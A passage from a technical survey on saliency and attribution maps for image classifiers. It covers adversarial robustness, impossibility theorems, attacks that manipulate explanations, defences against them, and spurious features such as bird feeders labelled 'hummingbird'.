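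| Dataset and method | Gini, standard | Gini, robust | ROAD, standard | ROAD, robust | ROS, standard | ROS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 7.26 | 9.19 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 4.25 | 4.48 |
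| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.74 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 5.56 | 5.60 |

Sparsity increased in every row, though only slightly on ImageNette, where the training budget was just 1/255. ROAD improved in three rows, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.01 in two, although Bhusal and colleagues describe robust models as typically more faithful. The change in sparsity doesn't predict the change in ROAD. Plain gradients on Fashion MNIST became much sparser without a higher ROAD score, while Integrated Gradients on ImageNette scored higher with almost no change in sparsity.

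The stability results point in two directions. When the researchers added noise that left the prediction unchanged, the robust networks' maps changed less than the standard ones' did. Yet ROS became worse in every row. Its definition helps to explain why:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

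Here $\phi$ is the attribution map, $z$ is the vector of logits, $x'$ is a nearby image with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Bhusal and colleagues read the worse scores as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, because a map that changes while the logits barely move seems unreliable. But ROS, like deletion, depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit also halves the gradients, so the relative change in the map stays the same, but the change in the logits is halved and ROS doubles. A robust network that reacts less to small changes can therefore get a worse score even if its map is steadier. Sparse maps are also penalized, because an attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a change of 200%, although nobody would see it. ROS on CIFAR-10 increased by only 5% to 10%, which these effects could account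 for.

The researchers tried to reverse the loss by inserting a smoothing block after an early layer of the robust network. The block blurs each activation map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps and adds them to the originals. Smoothing improved the robust network's ROS in all six comparisons, but on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was never better than the standard network's. On ImageNette, the ROAD score for plain gradients rose from 0.13 to 0.19, while clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66.6%. The 65 people who rated the attribution maps preferred those from the smoothed network.

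### When the model changes along with the map

All these comparisons are meant to measure how well a map describes its model, but they change the model along with the map, and each score depends on both. Ordinary comparisons of attribution methods avoid this problem by testing several methods on one network.

A result about attribution methods on one network may not carry over to another. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) compared measures of how stable attribution methods are, using well-trained networks and others deliberately trained to be less accurate. On chest X-rays, one measure ranked guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, third for the well-trained network and last for the badly trained one. In one comparison, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. The networks differed in accuracy, not adversarial robustness, but robust networks also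 usually have lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Testing maps by deleting pixels causes a related difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained for inputs changed in that way. The paper concerns language models, but the second condition is relevant to image classifiers. Adversarial training covers changes within the perturbation budget, so a robust network meets the condition for small changes and a standard network does not. Neither meets it for deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues blanked out 448 pixels at each step. If each of these moves by half the brightness range in all three colour channels, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 18, or six times a typical training budget of 3. The score of every map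 therefore depends partly on how the network reacts to images unlike those it was trained on.

One remedy is to compare each map with other rankings of the same pixels on the same network. In the four-pixel example, the best and worst possible deletion scores are 0.733 and 0.923 for the first classifier, and 0.667 and 0.855 for the second. Both correct maps get the best possible score, and the map with the first two pixels in the wrong order scores 8% of the way from best to worst. Nobody can find the best and worst rankings for a photograph, but the average score of many random rankings is easy to compute. Comparing a map's score with that average would show how much of a robust network's ROAD or deletion advantage comes from the map.

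### The impossibility theorems

Better tests would still leave a theoretical problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods cannot reliably answer basic questions about a model, however carefully they are computed. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input component, each component gets the score it would get on its own.

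Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one component slightly would raise or lower the output, and has only the attribution map to go by. Let specificity be the user's chance of correctly recognising a model of the first kind, and sensitivity the chance of recognising one of the second kind, both for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

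A user who ignored the map and tossed a coin would do equally well.

An attribution can be correct as a share of the score but useless for predicting the effect of a small change in the input. Two models with a single input component $x$ show this. The first computes $f_1(x) = x$. The second computes $f_2(x) = 1.5x$ up to $x = 0.8$ and $f_2(x) = 2 - x$ beyond that. Both give 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete method gives the component an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second.

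The theorems assume that, for any behaviour near the input, the class of models contains models that combine it with every continuation made of up to two linear pieces. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet this assumption. Robust training rules out some functions, so one might hope that the theorems don't apply to robust models.

Robustness in the usual sense doesn't help in the example. Suppose both models answer "yes" when the output is above 0.3, and an adversary may change $x$ by up to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.5, neither output falls below 0.5, so both models are robust at $x = 1$. Yet they still have the same attribution and opposite slopes. Adversarial training restricts the answers near the training images, but completeness depends on the output at a baseline such as a black image, which is usually much farther away than the adversary may move an image.

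A stronger restriction would break the theorem's premise but would not rescue much. Suppose no model in the class can change its output by more than $K$ per unit of the component, and the baseline lies a distance $D$ below the input. The attribution is then at most $KD$. If the output is flat or falling over the last stretch of length $\delta$ before the input, the model can only climb over the remaining distance, so

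$$\text{attribution} \le K(D - \delta)$$

A larger attribution shows that the output rises somewhere in that stretch. With $D = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, only attributions in the top tenth of the possible range are large enough to show this. Lower attributions are consistent with an output that rises there or one that falls.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might avoid in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time for suitable baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On both tables and images, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing when used to predict whether to raise or lower a component, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tables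 but were no better than guessing on images. Repeating the experiment with adversarially trained networks would show whether robust training improves these results.

There is some reason to expect an improvement for plain gradients, which are not complete and so fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to a component as long as the change is small enough. How small depends on how quickly the gradient varies. If it changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and component $j$ has gradient $g_j$, then the gradient correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall for every change smaller than

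$$\frac{2|g_j|}{\lambda}$$

Robust networks tend to have steadier gradients, which lowers $\lambda$, but their gradients are also smaller. Halving the logits, for example, halves both the gradient and $\lambda$, so their ratio and the range stay the same. A robust map is more reliable only if $\lambda$ falls by a larger factor than the gradient does, which is most likely for the map's few bright pixels.

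But a steadier map isn't always better. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards a change that would give the user the desired decision. Suppose a classifier accepts values below −1 and above 1, and a user can change the value by up to 1.2. The user must go down from −0.5 but up from 0.5. A continuous score must be zero somewhere in between, and there it gives no direction even though an acceptable value is within reach. Potyka and colleagues argue on similar grounds that people should expect stable explanations only where the model is stable.

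Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering specific questions about a model by running it many times on altered inputs. This works on both standard and robust models, but a person has to suspect that a feature, such as the branch behind a bird, influences the decision before testing it.

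## How explanations can be manipulated, and how far robust training protects them

An attacker can perturb an input to change the explanation instead of the label. The classifier still predicts "bird" with about the same confidence, but its attribution map highlights something else. This is most dangerous when people act on the map itself, as a doctor might when choosing where to take a biopsy. All the experiments below use images.

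### Changing the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small change $\delta$ that alters the map $I$ most without altering the label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two maps, for instance by how far the map's centre of mass moves. The search works like projected gradient descent, except that each step increases $D$ instead of the loss. The researchers attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In one example, the network still classified the image as "trailer truck", but all three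 maps now highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack.

Random changes also disturbed the maps. When the researchers moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the map hardly changed, so this count overstates the change a viewer would notice. Perturbations of the same size that were chosen to alter the maps disturbed them far more. Tests with random noise, like those that Bhusal and colleagues used to compare standard and robust networks, are therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

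Explanations that point to training examples have the same weakness. Influence functions estimate which training images contributed most to a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked them on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" increased, while the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

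An attacker can even choose what the new map will show. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed an image $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $h^t$ is the map the attacker wants, and $g$ is the network's vector of outputs. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search resists changes in the output. The team gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and turned another map into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tried 100 images for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. No label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

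### Curvature

Plain gradient maps can be manipulated because a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient of a score $S$ by approximately $\nabla^2 S(x)\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 S$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear classifier this matrix is zero, so no perturbation can change the map. A deep network can have large second derivatives even where its score is nearly flat.

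A made-up classifier with two pixels shows how this happens. Let its score be

$$S(x) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(500\, x_2)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 5 for the second, so the map shows the second as five times as important. Raising $x_2$ by about 0.003 reduces its gradient to zero. The attacker can also lower $x_1$ by 0.01 to keep the score unchanged. Both maps are correct at their own inputs, but the first poorly reflects the classifier's overall behaviour, because the second pixel can change the score by at most 0.02.

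Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. In the example, the surface is a curve with tight ripples, and the perpendicular turns by 79° over a distance of about 0.01. Their theorem limits how far it can turn. Write $n$ for the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ for two nearby points on the surface. Then

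$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ comes from softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

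As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, whose sharp corner at zero makes the bound grow without limit. On a strongly curved surface, two images can also be close in pixel values but far apart along the surface. The theorem covers only the plain gradient, although the attacks worked on all six methods.

### The bound for a single layer

Bhusal and colleagues derive a simpler bound for a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. For a nearby input $x'$, write $s = w \cdot x$ and $s' = w \cdot x'$. The gradient then changes by

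$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\;\|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, there is a point $\xi$ between $s$ and $s'$ where

$$H'(s') - H'(s) = H''(\xi)\,(s' - s)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|s' - s| = |w \cdot (x' - x)| \le \|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Putting these together,

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

Suppose $H$ is the logistic function, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.0962 in size, and $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Moving the input from $(0.12, 0.16)$ to $(0.18, 0.24)$ covers a distance of 0.1, so the gradient can change by at most 0.0962 × 25 × 0.1 = 0.241. It changes from $(0.590, 0.786)$ to $(0.447, 0.597)$, a difference of 0.237. The change is close to the bound because the input moved straight along $w$.

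The two gradients have the same proportions, 3 to 4, because the gradient of a one-layer model is a multiple of $w$ for every input. The bound limits how much the map can brighten or fade, but the map's relative scores can't change unless the gradient vanishes. No attack could move the highlight from a truck to a cloud. An attack can do that only if the model combines several units with different weights, like the two terms of the rippled classifier.

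Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, the direction that changes the gradient fastest also changes the prediction fastest, so an attack on the saliency map would also disturb the prediction. In deeper networks the two directions can be perpendicular, which lets an attacker change the map without changing the prediction.

### What adversarial training controls

Adversarial training constrains the prediction near each training image, but its objective contains no term for the gradient of the score at each point.

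The rippled classifier can be robust for this reason. Suppose it labels an image "bird" when the score is positive, and an adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.5. For an image with $x_1 = 1$, the score can't fall below 0.49, so the adversary can't change the label. The map is still easy to manipulate. Removing the ripples would raise the worst-case score by only 0.01, so it would barely reduce the training loss. The gradient-penalty approximation doesn't apply because these ripples reverse direction many times within the range of allowed changes.

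The example proves only that a robust classifier can have an unstable map. Adversarially trained networks usually have steadier gradients than standard ones, so they may resist attacks on their maps even though the training objective doesn't require it. Testing this requires attacks aimed at the map, which Boopathy and colleagues ran as part of a wider study of the link between labels and explanations.

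### Attacks on the label and their traces in the map

An attacker who changes the label may also want to keep the explanation looking normal. Earlier researchers had found this fairly easy. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue that it looked easy because those researchers compared the maps for only one class. They propose comparing the maps for both the true class $y$ and the attacker's class $y'$:

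$$D(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I(x, y) - I(x', y)\|_1 + \|I(x, y') - I(x', y')\|_1\Big)$$

If the scores in each map add up to the class score $f_c(x)$, then every attack that changes the label from $y$ to $y'$ satisfies

$$D(x, x') \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The bound holds because a total can't change by more than the sum of the changes in its parts. The map for "bird" must change by at least as much as the bird score falls, and the map for "truck" by at least as much as the truck score rises. For the label to change, the fall and the rise together must close the original gap between the scores. Suppose "bird" starts at 8 and "truck" at 2. An attack could raise "truck" to 8.1 and leave the bird score unchanged, so someone who compared only the bird maps might find no difference. But the truck map would have to change by at least 6.1, which makes $D$ at least 3.05,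 just above the bound of 3.

Boopathy and colleagues also searched for attacks that changed the label while keeping $D$ as small as possible. When an attack changed the label of a monkey photograph to "fish", increasing the attack's budget barely reduced the two-class measure, but other measures were easier to reduce.

This result is useful for training, where both the clean and the attacked image are available, but a person who receives only the attacked image has no clean map to compare with its map. An attacker could also spread a total change of 6.1 so thinly over thousands of pixels that nobody would see it. And the bound doesn't apply to the attacks of Ghorbani and Dombrowski, which leave the label unchanged.

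### Training for stable maps

The bound suggests a defence, because a network whose maps can't change much must also keep the same labels. Boopathy and colleagues added a term to the ordinary training loss that penalises the largest change in the maps that a perturbation within the budget could cause. The attacker's target class is unknown during training, so the penalty covers all the wrong classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. One version, Int, searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, while another, Int2, uses the perturbation that raises the classification loss most. An older method, IG-Norm, penalises changes in Integrated Gradients.

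They then attacked the maps directly. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the scores before and after the attack. The correlation is 1 if the order of the scores stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The training budget was 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.003 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Restricted ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Restricted ImageNet, ε = 10/255 |
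|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.366 | −0.085 | −0.085 | 0.761 | 0.619 |
| Adversarial | 0.910 | 0.857 | 0.136 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| IG-Norm | 0.662 | 0.278 | 0.094 | – | – |
| Int | 0.941 | 0.913 | 0.320 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Int2 | 0.941 | 0.918 | 0.351 | 0.977 | 0.939 |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 0.950 | 0.931 | 0.503 | – | – |

Adversarial training gave considerable protection even without a training penalty on the maps. On MNIST, it protected against attacks up to the size of the training budget, but the protection mostly disappeared for larger ones. On Restricted ImageNet, it still helped against attacks about 13 times larger than the training budget. Int and Int2 gave more protection on both datasets, but on Restricted ImageNet their clean accuracy was about 66%, compared with 79% for adversarial training.

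All these maps come from CAM, the coarse heat-map method, which Int and Int2 also used in training, so the results don't show that the networks' pixel gradients are equally stable. Using CAM also puts IG-Norm at a disadvantage, because IG-Norm stabilises a different kind of map from the one under attack.

Stable maps protected the labels, as the bound predicts. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, Int classified 27.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training, although Int never trained on the classification loss of attacked images. A stable label doesn't guarantee a stable map, since the rippled classifier keeps its label while its map changes.

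### Smoothing the explanation or the network

The curvature bound shrinks with $\beta$, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map with softplus in place of ReLU and a $\beta$ of around 1. The original network still makes the prediction. When the input to a ReLU unit moves from 0.1 to −0.1, its derivative drops from 1 to 0, while the derivative of softplus with $\beta = 1$ only drops from 0.525 to 0.475. They prove that, for a one-layer ReLU network, using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and infinitely many samples. It takes much less computation, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 samples.

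Smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The team also tested attacks on the smoothed map itself, which an attacker who knows about the defence could use. These attacks reproduced the target map less well and often needed more visible changes to the image. Smoothing therefore makes manipulation harder, but still possible.

A smoothed map, however, leaves out some of the network's real behaviour. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.01 would reduce the second pixel's score in the rippled classifier to almost zero everywhere. This is reasonable when $x_1 = 1$, because the second pixel can't change the label. But when $x_1 = 0.005$ and $x_2 = 0$, lowering the second pixel by 0.003 flips the label, and the smoothed map would not show this. The low fidelity of SmoothGrad in *Rethinking Robustness* may be partly due to such omissions.

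The smoothing block that Bhusal and colleagues put inside a robust network avoids this mismatch because the same smoothed network produces both the label and the map. However, the block requires users to switch to a different model, whereas softplus smoothing works on a network already in use. The researchers tested stability with noise that preserved the prediction, which doesn't measure how well the block would resist an attack designed to change the map.

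### Explanation-guided adversarial training

A stable map may still point to the wrong region, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, note about earlier defences. One of their own results helps to show why. Suppose two images differ only in the background, by $\Delta$. Let $\nabla_b f$ be the part of the gradient that belongs to the background, and let $\kappa$ limit how quickly the gradient can change. Then

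$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \|\nabla_b f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

Stabilising the map reduces only the second term. In the robust linear classifier for Gaussian data, that term is zero and no perturbation can change the map. But the background has a weight of 0.7, so changing its value from 0.8 to −0.8 lowers the score by 1.12. The stable map shows this dependence on the background correctly, but requiring the map to be stable does not reduce it.

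Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that tells the network where its map should point. Their method, announced in March 2026, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{egl}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

The first term of the training loss is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises differences in the predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM maps between a clean image and its attacked copy. The third compares the Grad-CAM map with a reference mask that marks the important regions. The last encourages concise maps, as well as consistent predictions and maps on blends of two images from the same class.

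The team use a greyscale copy of the image as the mask, to avoid paying people to mark the relevant regions. They reason that it captures object boundaries and contrast. But greyscale values measure brightness, so in a photograph of a dark animal on snow, the third term would reward a map that highlights the snow. The mask also contains no information about the label, so it can't distinguish a core feature from a spurious one.

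The researchers tested the method on eight image collections, four of them from wildlife cameras in different places. It had the highest accuracy under attack on all eight, often by a wide margin. On one camera's photographs, it scored 42.40%, while no other method reached 4%. But the main comparison leaves out ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the explanation terms.

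The evidence about the maps is less consistent. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the highlighted region and measures how much the class probability falls. The new method had the best score on five of the eight collections. The other test, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted region and measures how much the probability falls. A network with standard training did better than the new method on seven of the eight. Both tests share the weaknesses of other deletion tests.

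The method also differs from Int in its training attacks, which try to change the label while the network learns to keep its map steady. Int trains against changes chosen to distort the map itself, which is closer to the attack that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. Int2 also uses label attacks and held up about as well as Int in the tests on CAM, so the difference may matter little for coarse heat maps.

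### The network's instability and the method's

*Rethinking Robustness*, from December 2025, argues that when a small perturbation to an image changes its attribution map, comparisons of attribution methods often blame the method for the network's own instability. Two images can look alike to a person while the network responds to them quite differently, and a good explanation should then change too. For example, when random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added to copies of an image, a network in the study misclassified about half of them.

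The paper's alternative is to compare maps only between images that the network itself treats as similar. An image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ if it is nearby and the logit $F_y$ of the predicted class is nearly the same:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

The new metric is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. The researchers produce these images by training a small image generator for each photograph. The older measure takes the largest change in the map among nearby training images with the same predicted label. The new metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the paper's well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas guided backpropagation fell from third place to last on the older measure.

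A consistent ranking of methods can still be wrong. The metric measures the distance between raw scores, so a method that halved every pixel's score would appear twice as stable on any network. Such differences in scale could keep the order the same regardless of the quality of the explanations.

Requiring similar outputs also doesn't fully separate the method's fragility from the network's. In the rippled classifier, the two inputs have exactly the same score, so the metric counts them as similar and attributes the change in the map to the plain gradient. Yet the gradient is correct at both inputs, and the map changes because of the network's curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues had already made this distinction for their own attacks, saying that the method correctly measures sensitivity at each input and that the network is fragile. The new metric removes the effect of changes in the output,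 but these attacks work without such changes.

Correct local gradients are not enough for someone checking a decision if a change too faint to see would produce a different attribution map. The person would draw different conclusions from two images that look the same and have the same label. Changing the attribution method may hide this problem, but training a less curved network reduces its cause.

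### When the owner alters the model

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a different threat, in which a model's owner alters the model so that its explanations look innocent. The defences above don't address this threat. Their tests use altered images, and the training methods depend on the owner to apply them. An outside auditor with access to the weights could apply softplus smoothing without the owner's help, but Dombrowski and colleagues tested it against manipulated images, not manipulated models.

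## When a robust feature misleads

An explanation can mislead even if nobody tampers with the image or the model. A robust feature only has to stay correlated with the label when an adversary makes a small change, so it doesn't have to belong to the object. If a lake fills half of most duck photographs, it can be a robust feature of the class "duck", because an adversary who can change each pixel by only a few brightness steps can't turn the lake into a field.

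Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, deliberately built a feature of this kind. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes red and most images in the other five green, by adding 0.25 to one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times an attack budget of 8/255. They then trained networks in the standard way and attacked test images that had the same tints. Relying on the meaningless tint made the networks more robust. The more reliably it predicted the class, the more accurate they were under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images.

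### A background that reverses

In the Gaussian example, the object has a mean of 1.0, the background 0.8 and each of 400 faint pixels 0.05. Suppose someone uses the two trained classifiers in a new place, where the background goes with the opposite class and its mean is −0.8. If $\mu'$ stands for the new means, the accuracy is $\Phi(w \cdot \mu' / \|w\|_2)$, which gives

$$\text{standard: } \Phi\left(\frac{1 - 0.64 + 1}{1.625}\right) = 79.9\%, \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\left(\frac{0.9 - 0.56}{1.140}\right) = 61.7\%$$

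After the reversal, the standard classifier loses about 15 points and the robust one about 28. In the original data, the background supplied 24% of the standard classifier's average score for the correct class and 38% of the robust classifier's. The faint pixels contributed as much as the object to the standard classifier's score, but robust training had removed their contribution to the robust classifier's. These pixels still indicate the right class after the reversal.

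Both gradient maps show the same two bright spots, surrounded by many weak ones in the standard classifier's map and by black in the robust classifier's. The brightness of the background's spot relative to the object's is about the same in both maps, so a person can't tell from them that the robust classifier depends much more on the background staying the same. The maps don't change after the reversal either.

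Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would be more informative here. For the robust classifier's mistakes after the reversal, it would show that, on average, the background favoured the predicted class and the object weakly opposed it. The reader would still have to know whether to rely on the background or the object.

### Backgrounds in trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using 20 adversarially trained ResNets of two sizes, with five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets for each size. One test used ImageNet-9, a set of images made by pasting objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the backgrounds came from random images instead of other images of the same class. The drop was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and five of the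 ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. A ResNet50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the standard ResNet50 lost 9.7%.

They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Breaking this link hurt all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks more than it hurt the standard ones. They had fitted a new last layer to each network for this test, so the result is about the information in the features, not the original classifier's decisions.

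The robust networks may depend more on context only because they are less accurate. The ResNet50 with a budget of 5 classifies 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard network. Comparing the robust networks with equally inaccurate standard ones would settle this. The researchers did divide each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. For ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, the ratio was about the same for all the networks. For ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects in unusual places and positions, it was lower for the robust ones. This suggests that robust networks have a particular problem with unfamiliar settings, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the rotation of the objects. A person checking a robust model's decisions faces the same risk whichever explanation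 is right.

The difference between the two test sets also helps explain the medical results of Mouton and colleagues, whose robust models did better than standard ones on most corrupted scans. Noise and blur damage fine detail but leave each background with its usual class, so a model can do well on corrupted scans and still fail when the background changes.

### Features that people labelled as spurious

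Since people can visualise a robust network's features, they can try to sort them into core and spurious ones. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet* for 232 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. For each class, they chose the five entries of the penultimate layer that contributed most to the class score on average. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each entry after seeing a description of the class, the five photographs that activated the entry most, heat maps of where it responded, and copies of the photographs altered to increase its value. By majority vote, they judged that 160 of the 1,160 entries responded to a separate object or the background, including all five entries for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

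The altered photographs were useful because a heat map alone can be ambiguous. In one case, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered photograph showed that the entry responded to the wires.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such pair. One feature, which seems to respond to mountains, was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the class, so people can't tell by looking at the feature alone.

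The workers also interpreted spurious features less reliably. When the researchers added photographs that activated a feature less strongly, for 96.5% of the core features most workers agreed that the heat maps still marked the same thing, compared with 86.8% of the spurious features.

These labels come from a robust network, but Singla and Feizi used them to test standard networks. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of their photographs of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Adding noise to the regions of any spurious feature, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to the regions of any core feature reduced it by at most 4.6. However, Singla and colleagues later pointed out that the heat map of a spurious feature can also cover much of the object, so part of the loss may come from noise on the bird itself.

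Their revised measure adds noise either to an enlarged core region or to everything outside it, always on the same images. If $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise inside it, and $\bar a$ the average of the two, the relative core sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, which prevents a network from scoring badly just because it tolerates noise everywhere. Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Architecture mattered more, with convolutional networks averaging 0.41 and transformers 0.23. The core regions come from a robust network's features, so they may leave out parts of the object that only standard networks use. That would lower the standard networks' scores, so the true effect of adversarial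 training could be somewhat larger.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

A network can use a background as supporting evidence without mistaking it for the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are worse because they are enough to produce the label when the object is absent.

They used a robust ResNet50 from Boreiko and colleagues. For each class, they multiplied the activations of the penultimate layer by the weights for that class, then applied principal component analysis to find the directions in which the class's training photographs differed most. This splits the class score exactly into contributions $\alpha_l$ from the components, plus a constant:

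$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

The researchers started from a plain grey image and increased one component's contribution at a time. For "hummingbird", one of the pictures this produced showed a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one is visible in another 15%. One researcher inspected ten components for every ImageNet class, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, they had 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

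Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for real photographs that contained only the spurious feature. They found feeders that the robust network and three standard ones all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti they all labelled "freight car", and plants they all labelled "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is an ImageNet class. These photographs are more convincing than ones with noise or masks, because they could occur in ordinary use. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that fooled all four networks, so the examples prove that such errors happen but not how often.

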